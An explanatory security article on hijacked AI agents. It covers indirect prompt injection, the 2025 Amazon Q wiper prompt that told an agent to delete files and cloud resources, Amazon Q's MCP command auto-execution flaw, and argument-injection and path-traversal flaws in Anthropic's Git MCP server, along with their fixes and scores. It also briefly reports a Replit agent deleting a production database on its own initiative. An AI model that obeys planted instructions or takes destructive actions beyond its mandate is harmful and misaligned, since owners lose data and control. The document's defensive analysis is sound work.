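# Destructive tool use by hijacked AI agents: deletion, shutdown, server-side request forgery and parameter injection

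## How an outsider comes to control an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software that can open files, query databases and fetch web pages. Many can also cause damage. An agent that tidies a shared drive needs the power to delete from it, and an agent that looks after a company's servers needs the power to restart them or switch them off. An outsider can gain the use of these powers, often without logging in to anything. They write text where the agent will come across it while working, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. An agent that carries out an outsider's instructions with its owner's permissions is called a hijacked agent.

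The result may be an emptied folder, an altered database or a stopped service. It may also be a network request, sent from inside the owner's systems, that returns passwords the outsider could not otherwise reach.

### The loop and the protocol

A language model produces only text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its parameters. An ordinary program called the tool server receives each call and carries it out on files, databases, networks or devices. The server returns a result, which is added to the text the model reads before it decides on its next call. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides this cycle into planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the agent's state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

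The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, gives agents and tool servers a common language. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that the user sees; the MCP documentation gives Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples. The host connects to the model, controls which servers are allowed, and handles authorisation and consent. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. A server offers tools and may run on the user's own machine or on the internet.

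Under this design, the host keeps the full conversation history, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This protects privacy, since a weather service does not need to see the owner's email. However, a tool server that receives a request to delete a file can check the file's path but cannot tell whether the owner wanted the file deleted. The July 2026 version of the protocol also removed sessions, which a writer for the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a break with the earlier standard, so each request now stands alone. The model or a person on the host's side therefore has to judge the purpose of any call.

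Whoever builds the host largely decides how much of that judgement falls to a person. Tools in MCP are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without being told to. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that lets a model delete files while nobody watches still conforms. Servers, by contrast, must validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, and have had to since the first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification.

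### Why planted text works

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, ticket or log entry. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. That sentence can decide the outcome even though the candidate has no account on the recruiter's system and no contact with the model.

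An attacker can plant such text in many other places. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists document repositories, databases, source code, knowledge bases and search indexes among the stores where an adversary might leave it. A tool's own description can also carry it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) explain in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* that agents read these descriptions to decide how to use a tool, so a malicious description can steer an agent before it has called any tool.

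David C wrote the post to warn readers with a background in web security against the comparison they tend to make with SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In SQL injection, text that an outsider typed into a form ends up inside a query, and the database executes part of it as a command. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as CWE-89. Parameterised queries prevent it completely by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

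Nobody has an equivalent for language models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's document, and nothing in the mechanism gives one more authority than another. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to prioritize its instructions or by putting markers around outside content. But David C points out that these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection.

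Dehghantanha concludes that people who build agents should treat the model as an untrusted code generator, check its output before anything executes it, and assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a worst-case assumption, since in practice a model will ignore many planted instructions. But an attacker can reword and try again, and a single success may be enough to lose a database.

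### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of accident a confused deputy problem. The deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them (CWE-441). Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine on whose behalf it was writing.

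An agent is in the same position, but it has broader permissions and treats far more kinds of input as requests. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, its general entry for such attacks, describes adversaries who go through an agent to reach tools they could not otherwise use. David C distinguishes agents from the older cases because programmers could repair the compiler, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". An agent's designer should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If that is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

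### Two routes to damage

A hijacked agent can do harm through a tool that works as its developer intended. For example, a deletion tool may delete a file that it is permitted to delete but that the owner wanted to keep. Patching the tool would not prevent this, because the tool has no defect. In one such case, an outsider inserted an instruction to wipe data into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant.

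The other route is a defect in the tool, which accepts a parameter that makes it do something it was never meant to do. This happened with Anthropic's tool server for Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The server's developer can fix the defect once for all users by adding the missing check. Anyone who can send calls to the server directly can exploit the defect without hijacking a model.

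Research on agents has focused more on unwanted requests than on defective tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer to the agent taking in tool output without a label showing how far to trust it. Chu concludes that a defence which does not add such labels treats only symptoms. This is persuasive for planted instructions but not for defective tools, because labelling incoming text does not protect a server that fails to check a file path. Chu's search also largely left out vendors' security advisories, where such flaws appear.

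Besides SQL injection, which affects any database tool that pastes a parameter straight into its query, three classes of flaw matter for the cases.

- Parameter injection is supplying a tool parameter that the underlying program reads as an option or command instead of as data. Where the program is a command-line one, the name is argument injection (CWE-88). Such programs commonly recognise an option by a leading hyphen, so a tool that passes on a file name without looking at its first character may let whoever chose the name change the program's behaviour.
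- Path traversal (CWE-22) is supplying a file path that leads outside the directory where the tool should stay, for instance by stepping up into the parent folder. The server has to work out where the path really ends and compare that place with the permitted directory. Comparing the text of the path is not enough.
- Server-side request forgery, or SSRF (CWE-918), is making a server send a network request to an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. On a cloud machine the usual prize is the metadata service, an address inside the machine that hands out its configuration and temporary credentials.

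### One deletion, followed through five points

Suppose a small publisher has an agent that manages a project folder. Its tool server offers a tool that deletes one file, given the file's path as the only parameter. The tool should work only inside the project folder. The owner asks the agent to read the week's incoming documents and clear out old drafts. One document, from a freelance designer, contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to delete the finished layout too. The layout is in the project folder, so deleting it is an ordinary use of the tool. In a more serious version, the instruction names the accounts file in a neighbouring folder. That attack works only if the server is vulnerable to path traversal, meaning that it accepts a path leading outside the project folder.

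The earliest place to stop either deletion is in the content the agent reads. Filtering for suspicious phrases is a weak defense, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. A stronger rule, which David C takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. The freelancer has no right to delete the publisher's files, so an agent reading the freelancer's document should not have access to the deletion tool. MITRE recommends a milder measure, which is to block automatic tool calls, or ask the user to confirm them, once untrusted data has entered the model's context. Both approaches are less convenient for the owner, who wanted the reading and the clearing done in one go and now has to split the job or answer confirmation requests.

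If the injected line reaches the model, the model may still not follow it. Training makes this more likely, and a capable model might well detect that housekeeping instructions are out of place in a supplier's document, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore them.

Once the model has chosen an action, it produces a tool call with a definite parameter, which ordinary software can inspect before the call runs. The host can show the owner the path and ask for approval, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends for sensitive operations. An owner who notices the name of the finished layout will probably refuse. But Huang and colleagues describe how users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tire of clicking and approve commands in batches, and how the interface may cut off the part of a command that matters. If the layout is item 31 in a list of 40 drafts, the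 owner may approve its deletion along with the rest. MITRE advises matching the amount of human approval to the consequences of the action, which would mean few questions about drafts and a separate one about anything final.

The server's check comes next, and it affects the two versions differently. A server that resolves the path and refuses anything outside the project folder will stop the deletion of the accounts file every time, however the attacker phrased the request, because the check does not involve the model. It will allow the deletion of the layout, because that path is valid. The developer could still limit the damage by having the tool move files to a recycle bin or by capping the number of deletions per hour.

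The operating system's permissions are the last barrier. The server runs under a user account, and least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, would confine that account to the project folder. The accounts file would then be safe even if the server's developer forgot the path check, but the layout would still be exposed unless someone had made it read-only. The path check and the permissions can therefore protect the accounts file whatever the model does, while the layout's safety depends mostly on what the agent reads, how the model interprets it and whether the owner is paying attention.

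### How MITRE and OWASP classify the threat

MITRE added *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* to ATLAS as AML.T0101 on 25 November 2025. The entry covers adversaries who invoke an agent's tool "capable of performing mutative operations", meaning operations that change or remove data, in order to destroy data and interrupt access to systems and services. MITRE rates the technique "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. The two-sentence entry does not specify how the adversary gained use of the tool, so it covers both unwanted requests and defective tools.

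The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common flaws many developers work from, published a top ten for agents in December 2025. Tool misuse is the second entry, ASI02, and was among the threats OWASP (2025) highlighted at the launch. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives Amazon Q as the example. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, adds a hypothetical example in which a tool accepts a plain-language order to clean out old items, and an attacker's input leads the agent to count valid records as old and delete them.

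OWASP's categories are not always easy to apply. The hijacking itself has a separate entry (ASI01), and so does the abuse of inherited credentials (ASI03), for which Sotiropoulos uses the term "confused deputy". When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, the incident fell under rogue agents (ASI10) because the agent had made up the maintenance task itself. ASI02 fits best where a legitimate tool does harm while staying within policy and permissions. Sotiropoulos does mention attackers who influence a tool's arguments, but a server that follows a path out of its own folder has broken its policy, so the CWE number describes that case more exactly.

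## The deletion instruction shipped in Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 an outsider got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The instruction was in the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). The instruction failed, and Amazon says it affected no customer's resources.

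### From a leaked token to a public release

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, keeps the extension's source code in a public repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, but only accounts with write permission can commit it (add it to the project). CodeBuild, the AWS service that automatically compiles and tests new code, held a GitHub token, a string of characters that works like a password. The token allowed whoever held it to commit code, and AWS conceded in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that it was "inappropriately scoped".

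In a further bulletin, AWS (2025) explained how an outsider could obtain such a token. CodeBuild could automatically build a stranger's pull request, which meant running the stranger's code. That code could copy the build environment's memory and extract the token. After researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness, AWS investigated and found that an intruder had already used it against two repositories, one for the extension and one for a toolkit for .NET programmers.

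The pull request that leaked the token has not been found. On his blog, mbgsec (2025), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, quotes the intruder as telling the news site 404 Media that they opened it in late June. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity for June and found nothing in the repository from the intruder's known account, but the intruder may have used another account.

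In Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, Bargury pieced together the next steps from GitHub's records. On Sunday 13 July the intruder made two commits, twenty minutes apart. The first put the deletion order into a backup file outside the extension's main code. The second changed the packaging script to fetch that file and build it into the extension, but only for a production release, so tests ran on clean code. The intruder gave the second commit the same message as another account's unrelated change, which made it look routine.

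AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained the deletion instruction, at 20:29 UTC on 17 July. Late the next day the project's maintainers removed the intruder's packaging change, and version 1.85.0 came out at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. The tampered version was the latest release for about 31 hours. Some press reports, including *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025), date the clean version to 24 July, but GitHub's records show that it was released on 19 July.

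AWS replaced the release before it told anyone why. It published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, hours after 404 Media broke the story. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, criticised the company for withdrawing 1.84.0 without a notice. The criticism is fair, because anyone still running that version had no reason to check their machine in the meantime. The first version of the bulletin was also misleading, because AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected end-users. AWS acknowledged in its 25 July revision that the malicious code went out with the extension.

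### What the order could have reached

When VS Code loaded the extension, the planted code tried to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with every tool approved in advance, so the user would not have to confirm any action. The code included instructions in plain English for the agent to delete the user's files, starting with the home directory, and then find the cloud accounts set up on the machine. In those accounts, the agent was to shut down virtual machines and delete stored data and user accounts.

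None of the tools had a flaw, since deleting a file and shutting down a virtual machine are ordinary operations and all the parameters would have been valid. A path check like the one that protected the publisher's accounts file would not have helped, because a coding agent has good reason to work in its user's home directory.

The attack was also harder for the model to detect than an indirect prompt injection, where the instruction appears out of place. This instruction would have arrived where the owner's request normally goes, so the model could not have told from the placement that a stranger had written it. The model might still have refused such a drastic instruction.

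The damage would have depended on what each user had access to. The agent would have run under the user's own account, so it could have deleted whatever that user could delete. In the cloud, it would have had the permissions of the stored credentials. A student with no cloud account would have lost coursework. A developer with read-only cloud credentials would have lost local files but no cloud resources. An administrator with full rights over a company's production systems could have lost the company's servers and data as well as the files on their laptop.

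The install count is a poor measure of how many people were at risk because it covers every installation since the extension first appeared. AWS's bulletin gives no figure for version 1.84.0. The attack also could only work on machines that had the command-line tool.

The intruder chose to work through an agent, though they could already run code on the machine of anyone who installed the release. That code could have deleted files or stolen credentials directly. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports the intruder's claim that they could have done much more damage. In TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*, Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard argues that AI was only the bait and that the real failure was in how AWS managed its credentials.

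That is right about the cause, but the agent changed what a destructive payload looks like. David Strauss of the web-hosting company Pantheon points out in the same article that a change to a plain-language string can now alter what software does. The intruder used a paragraph of English to tell the agent to find cloud accounts and empty them, and didn't have to write a program that worked out how to do it. A reviewer looking for dangerous code could mistake such a paragraph for documentation. Outsiders have also left similar deletion instructions on public web pages, which requires no access to a release.

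### Why the order failed

AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error. The intruder told 404 Media that they had planted "a wiper designed to be defective" as a warning and to see whether Amazon would own up.

There is little evidence on whether the error was intentional. The Stack calls it "likely intentional" and quotes Bargury on the intruder's skill in studying the build scripts, keeping the instruction separate from the code that fetched it and choosing a Sunday. Someone that careful could probably have written a working command. However, careful people also make syntax errors, and an intruder whose attack has failed in public has an obvious reason to say they meant no harm.

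Some users reported that the code ran on their machines without causing damage. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, treats this as a reason to question Amazon's safeguards. These reports seem to contradict the bulletin, which describes the code as "unsuccessful in executing". However, according to the incident's entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, the code runs when the extension starts, but the error prevents a successful call to the command-line tool (reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217*, 2025). Users could therefore have seen the code start without losing anything.

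Quinn doubted that Amazon could know that nobody had lost data. The instruction was for the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine, which AWS could not inspect. This objection was strong on 23 July, when AWS had not yet mentioned a syntax error, but it is weaker now. If the same faulty line went to everyone, AWS could tell from the code alone that the call would fail. In December, an Amazon spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2025) that the incident had affected no customer resources.

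### The score of 4.0

Amazon gave CVE-2025-8217 a score of 4.0 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of how serious a flaw is. The flaw scored 5.1 under the newer version 4.0, and both scores count as medium severity.

The version 3.1 score is the sum of exploitability (how easily an attacker can use the flaw) and impact (the harm that follows). Exploitability was about 2.5, fairly high for an attack that runs on the user's own machine, because the code needed no privileges and no action by the user. Impact was only 1.4 because Amazon rated the effect on integrity (whether data stays unaltered) as low and the effects on confidentiality and availability as none. The sum, 3.93, rounds up to 4.0.

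A working deletion order would have had a high impact on both integrity and availability. Changing only those two values in the formula gives a score of 7.7 (high). If the scorer also treats the cloud account as a separate system to which the damage spreads, the score is 9.0 (critical).

A CVSS score of 4.0 is reasonable for the code that AWS shipped, because the script, which the entry's title calls "inert", could not work and so had little impact. But the score is far too low for the incident as a whole. An outsider had gained control over what went into an official release, and without one faulty line in the script the score would have been high or critical. CVSS rates a flaw in a particular version of a product and does not account for near misses. AWS also used the same CVE number for the theft of the token, so the theft, which was the more serious half of the incident, never received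 its own score.

The release process had other weaknesses. The cloud security company Wiz reported another CodeBuild misconfiguration to AWS on 25 August 2025, and AWS fixed it in September, according to The Hacker News (2026). AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) lists four more repositories in which an outsider could have gained administrative permissions because the filter for recognising trusted contributors was too loose. One of them holds AWS's software development kit for JavaScript.

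### Commands from a project's configuration file

The intruder of July 2025 had to break into AWS's build process to reach users. A flaw that Wiz found in April 2026 required only that a developer open the wrong project. It has the number CVE-2026-12957, and it was in Language Servers for AWS, the background program on which the Amazon Q extensions for VS Code and three other editors or editor families run. (A language server supplies an editor with coding help and is not a language model.)

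Amazon Q supports MCP, and a project folder could contain a configuration file listing the tool servers for the assistant to use and the commands to start the local ones. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how Amazon Q read this file from the open project and ran the commands in it. A stranger who shared a project could therefore run commands on the machine of a developer who opened it. The commands also inherited the developer's environment, which often includes cloud credentials and access keys. Wiz built a test project whose configuration file contained a command that sent details of the developer's active AWS session to another server. The same access would have let an attacker delete whatever the developer had permission to delete.

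The host, which is responsible for obtaining the user's consent, did not ask the user before running a command from a file that a stranger might have written. Exploiting this defect did not require hijacking a model. Amazon added the missing check in version 1.65.0 of the language server, which it deployed on 12 May 2026. The assistant now warns about an untrusted server and lets the user read and reject its command.

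AWS and Wiz disagree about how much consent the old version required. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". A workspace is an open project folder, and VS Code can ask users whether they trust a folder's authors before enabling everything in it. Wiz reports "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check", and says the victim only had to open the folder and activate Amazon Q.

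AWS may be referring to the editor's general question about the folder, while Wiz may mean that Amazon Q itself never asked about the servers. But Wiz also states that no trust check stopped the commands in untrusted folders. If so, a developer who answered "no" to the editor was still exposed, whereas on AWS's account that answer would have protected them. It is unclear from the two published accounts which is correct.

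AWS's scoring fits Wiz's version slightly better. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) reproduces the entry, in which Amazon rated the user's role in the attack as "passive". CVSS 4.0 uses that word for involuntary actions that do not override a protection, which does not fit accepting a trust prompt well. Even if AWS is right, agreeing to work on a project is much less specific than agreeing to run a particular command with one's cloud credentials.

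The flaw scored 7.8 under CVSS version 3.1, nearly twice the score of the 2025 incident, although its CVE entry records no known exploitation. For this flaw, Amazon rated what an attacker could do, and it rated the potential impact as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Wiz lists similar flaws in other coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. AWS is replacing Amazon Q Developer with its newer coding tool, Kiro. It closed Q Developer to new sign-ups in May 2026 and will end support for the editor extensions on 30 April 2027. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes a related flaw in Kiro, where planted instructions could make it run code through its MCP settings files without asking the user. An update of 1 August 2025 added a confirmation step, but only for users who run Kiro in supervised mode.

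## Parameter injection and file deletion in Anthropic's Git tool server

On 20 January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the tools of Anthropic's Git tool server. An outsider who could plant text where an agent would read it, such as a project's README file, could use the flaws to empty, delete or read files well outside the project the owner was working on. The deletion order planted in Amazon Q, by contrast, relied on tools that worked as designed.

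The server, mcp-server-git, is a reference implementation, an example for other developers to learn from. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, calls it the one "developers are expected to copy" in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). People also run it unmodified. ecosyste.ms' *mcp-server-git* shows about 53,500 downloads in one month around September 2025, when none of the flaws had a released fix, though some of these were probably automated installations.

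Git keeps a project's history in a hidden subfolder, and a folder with such a history is called a repository. Each saved state of the project is a commit. A branch is a named line of commits, and switching branches changes the files in the folder to match the new branch. The server offers about a dozen tools for working with repositories, and each takes a parameter called repo_path that specifies which repository to use.

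### CVE-2025-68145: a limit the server ignored

An owner can start the server with the --repository setting to limit the agent to one repository, but the server never enforced that limit. It opened whatever repository a call's repo_path pointed to, without checking that path against the setting. An agent meant to work only on a website project could therefore read the history of a payroll project on the same machine, or commit changes to it.

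MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) classifies this as path traversal. The case was unusually simple because the attacker only had to supply the other repository's full path, without disguising it or stepping up through parent folders.

Users noticed the problem months before Cyata did, without any attack. In March 2025 the project's public tracker already held a complaint, #604, that the server ignored the setting, and the developer sparesparrow had proposed a fix. *Resolve #604 Running mcp-server-git with uvx gives full disk access* would make a server limited to one repository ignore repo_path and always use that repository. This design is stronger than checking the parameter, because a hijacked agent cannot misuse a value that the server doesn't read. A project member labelled the proposal an "enhancement" on 27 March and relabelled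 it a "bug" on 8 July.

### CVE-2025-68143: a repository in any folder

The ignored limit alone did not give "full disk access", because most folders are not repositories and the server's other tools would have failed there. The git_init tool, which creates a new repository, removed that obstacle. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), git_init worked in any directory the server could access, and the other Git tools could then be used there.

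Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes how an attacker could expose private files by having the agent turn a folder of login keys into a repository and then use the server's reading tools to bring the contents into the model's context. This doesn't deliver the keys to the attacker, as Cyata acknowledges, because the hijacked agent would still need a way to send them out, such as a tool for email or web requests.

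Combining the Git server with a tool that writes files also allowed an attacker to run code on the owner's machine.

### CVE-2025-68144: a version name that Git took for an option

The third flaw is parameter injection. The git_diff tool compares the project with an earlier version and returns the differences as text. The caller names the version, usually a branch or a commit, in a parameter called target. The server passed that value to Git's command-line program without checking it.

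Git treats a command-line word that begins with a hyphen as an option, and otherwise looks for a version or file of that name. One comparison option makes Git write the result to a file instead of returning it. A caller who put that option where the version name belonged could overwrite any file that the server's user account could write to. MITRE's record of CVE-2025-68144 (2025) lists the same missing check in git_checkout, the tool for switching branches.

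The better-known defences against injected commands, which often involve stripping or escaping characters such as semicolons, don't help here. A semicolon can start a second command when a program passes text to the system's command interpreter, but argument injection works within the intended command. It relies on a hyphen, an ordinary character that appears in many legitimate branch names.

The tool's schema did not help either. A schema is the description of a tool's parameters that the server publishes so that a model knows how to call it. For git_diff, it requires target to be a string of text, and an option meets that requirement as well as "main" does. Git distinguishes a version from an option only later, when it interprets the string.

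A more precise schema could have handled some of the validation. JSON Schema, the format that MCP uses, lets a developer specify a pattern that excludes values beginning with a hyphen. But a schema is fixed in advance, so it cannot establish whether a branch exists in a given repository or where a path leads on a given disk. The server has to check those when the call arrives.

The tool also has an optional parameter, context_lines, the number of unchanged lines to show around each difference. The server appended this value to an option it had written itself, so Git could read it only as that option's setting. But the server passed the target parameter as a separate argument, so the caller could use it to supply an option.

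Glama's *git_diff*, a directory page that reproduces the repaired code, shows that the schema still specifies only a string. The code also now labels the tool as read-only and non-destructive, which records what the developer intended the tool to do. A host might use these labels to decide which calls can go ahead without asking the owner. That would have been a mistake with the flawed version, in which a tool for viewing differences could overwrite a file.

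### Two kinds of "deletion"

Cyata describes both git_diff and git_init as ways to delete files, but the results are quite different for the owner.

With git_diff, Git replaces the file's contents with the output of the comparison, which Cyata says is empty in most cases. The file stays in the folder under the same name, so MITRE's word, "overwrites", is more accurate than "deletion". The owner can recover the old contents from Git only if someone had already committed the file, and otherwise needs a backup.

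With git_init, the file disappears from its folder but Git keeps a copy. If a file belongs to one branch but not another, Git removes it from the folder when someone switches to the branch without it. An attacker who had created a repository around a private file could therefore make the file disappear by switching branches. The owner can restore it by switching back, but only if they notice the repository they didn't create. Cyata recommends watching for unexpected .git directories for this reason.

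The immediate effect may be the same. Cyata's example for git_init is the file that lists which keys can be used to log in to a computer remotely. If that file is missing or empty, its owner may be locked out of the computer that holds the copy.

### How the fix works

The project removed git_init because the server is meant for existing repositories. 0dd's *Fix: Git Server Path Restriction* deletes the tool, its schema and its documentation, and adds almost nothing. This prevented the recoverable kind of deletion in folders that were not repositories. Attackers could still overwrite files through git_diff until the project added parameter checks.

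The server now rejects any version name that begins with a dash. It looks up any other name in the repository and rejects it if no such version exists. For repo_path, the server resolves both the configured path and the requested path to their real locations by following any links and parent-folder steps. The requested location must lie within the configured one.

Suppose an owner has limited the server to the repository /home/ana/website, which has a branch called main. These four values are all harmless, but the fixed server accepts only one of them.

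| Parameter | Value | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | `main` | Accepted by the dash and version checks | It has no leading dash and names an existing branch |
| target | `--stat` | Rejected by the dash check | Git would read it as an option that adds a summary of the changes |
| target | `README.md` | Rejected by the version check | It has no leading dash, but it names a file and not a version |
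| repo_path | `/home/ana/website/../letters` | Rejected by the path check | The two dots step up a folder, so the real location is /home/ana/letters |

The old server would have accepted all four. Git would have printed the extra summary for `--stat` and shown only the changes to `README.md` for the file name. If the letters folder were a repository, the server would have opened it. The `--stat` option is harmless, but the server can reject it without keeping a list of dangerous options, because a legitimate version name should never look like an option.

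The path in the last row begins with the name of the permitted folder, so a server that compared only the text would accept it. It would also accept /home/ana/website-old, a different folder whose name starts with the same letters. A link inside the website folder that points somewhere else is even harder to spot, because its name doesn't show where it leads. Resolving the path reveals where the dots and the link lead, and comparing whole folder names rules out website-old.

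The dash check is needed as well as the version check because, as a comment in the repaired code warns, someone could create a version whose name begins with a dash. That name would pass the lookup, and Git would still read it as an option. In January 2026 olaservo (2026), a member of the project, pointed out that the server's own tool for creating branches still accepted such names, and proposed refusing them there as well. The dash check in git_diff and git_checkout already prevented any harm.

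Git's developers have long dealt with the same ambiguity. Git's manual recommends placing a special marker before a name from an untrusted source to mark the end of the options. This keeps data separate from instructions on the command line, roughly as parameterised queries do in a database. Git's *connect*, a change to the code that contacts other repositories, rejects paths that look like options.

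The December checks did not cover the file paths passed to git_add, the tool that selects files for the next commit, so the server didn't check whether those paths led outside the repository. An agent could therefore add a private file from elsewhere on the disk to the project's history. If someone later published that history, the file would be published too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes the fix, released in version 2026.1.14. Olaservo had drafted a new path check for the server, but 0dd, who had reported the flaw, suggested using Git's own command instead, because it already refuses files from outside the repository. The project adopted 0dd's suggestion.

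That fix works because Git enforces the boundary of a repository when it adds files, so the server gained a check by handing the job to Git's command line. In git_diff, passing a value to the command line was the problem. Git can read a word beginning with a dash as an option, even if it came from an outsider who was supposed to supply a name, so the server has to check for that itself.

The path check has also become stricter. A repository can contain a file that redirects Git to a history stored elsewhere, so a folder may be inside the allowed path while the data Git uses is outside it. According to the current documentation, *mcp-server-git*, the server refuses a nested repository whose redirects lead outside the allowed path.

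### From the first report to the release

Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The report covered the ignored limit and the use of git_init to read files. A day later it was marked "informative", HackerOne's label for a report that contains useful information but does not call for a fix. Cyata doesn't give a reason for the decision.

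Cyata's researchers then looked for a more direct impact. They found the option injection in git_diff and a way to run code, and reported both on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

Version 2025.9.25, without git_init, came out on 25 September. The release list in piwheels' *mcp-server-git* shows another version on 25 November, eleven weeks after Anthropic had accepted the report. Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145* lists that version among those that still did not enforce the limit. The remaining fixes were added to the code on 17 December, the day GitHub published the three CVE records, and were released on 18 December, 177 days after the first report. Cyata published the details a month later.

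The first decision is partly understandable, because the June report showed no way to destroy anything or send a file to an attacker. But it did show that a setting people relied on for protection did nothing, which is a defect whether or not an attacker can exploit it. The later delay is harder to defend, because the two checks on a version name take only a few lines and a proposed path check had been public since March. Anyone who read the tracker during those nine months could have learned that the limit did not work.

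TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaws.

### Conflicting scores and version numbers

Published severity scores for the three flaws range from medium to critical.

| Flaw | First fixed release | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, repository in any folder | 2025.9.25 | 6.5 (medium) | 8.8 (high) |
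| CVE-2025-68144, option read from a version name | 2025.12.18 | 6.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |
| CVE-2025-68145, limit ignored | 2025.12.18 | 6.4 (medium) | 8.1 (high) or 9.1 (critical) |

GitHub, which issued the CVE records, gave the scores under version 4.0. The high scores under version 3.1 appear in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). Some of the confusion comes from The Hacker News, which mistakenly swaps the scores for CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145.

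Cyata told SiliconANGLE that the gap between medium and high reflects the more granular method of CVSS 4.0. GitHub's ratings also explain part of the gap. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent" systems, meaning others affected as a result, and gives the second less weight. In all three cases, GitHub rated the harm to the server itself as none and recorded all the harm under subsequent systems.

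A similar flaw shows how much the score depends on that choice. In September 2026 VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* described a different Git tool server that also failed to check for a leading dash and let a caller write files outside the repository. VulnCheck also used CVSS 4.0 but scored the flaw 8.7. It counted the damage as harm to the vulnerable system and assumed that the attack required no user participation, whereas GitHub had assumed passive participation. The overwritten files are usually on the same computer as the server and belong to the same person, so the higher score is more useful to an owner deciding how quickly to update.

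The two version 3.1 scores for CVE-2025-68145 differ only in whether the attack requires user action. GitLab's 8.1 is for an attack that does, and the 9.1 in CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) is for one that doesn't. Either can be right, depending on the agent. User action is required if the owner has to ask the agent to summarise a poisoned page, but not if the agent works through new tickets automatically every night.

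CVELogic also shows an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, which CVSS does not cover. In spring 2026 this estimate was below 0.2% for each of the three flaws. It is weaker evidence for this kind of flaw than for an attack on public web servers, because nobody may ever notice a file emptied on a developer's laptop.

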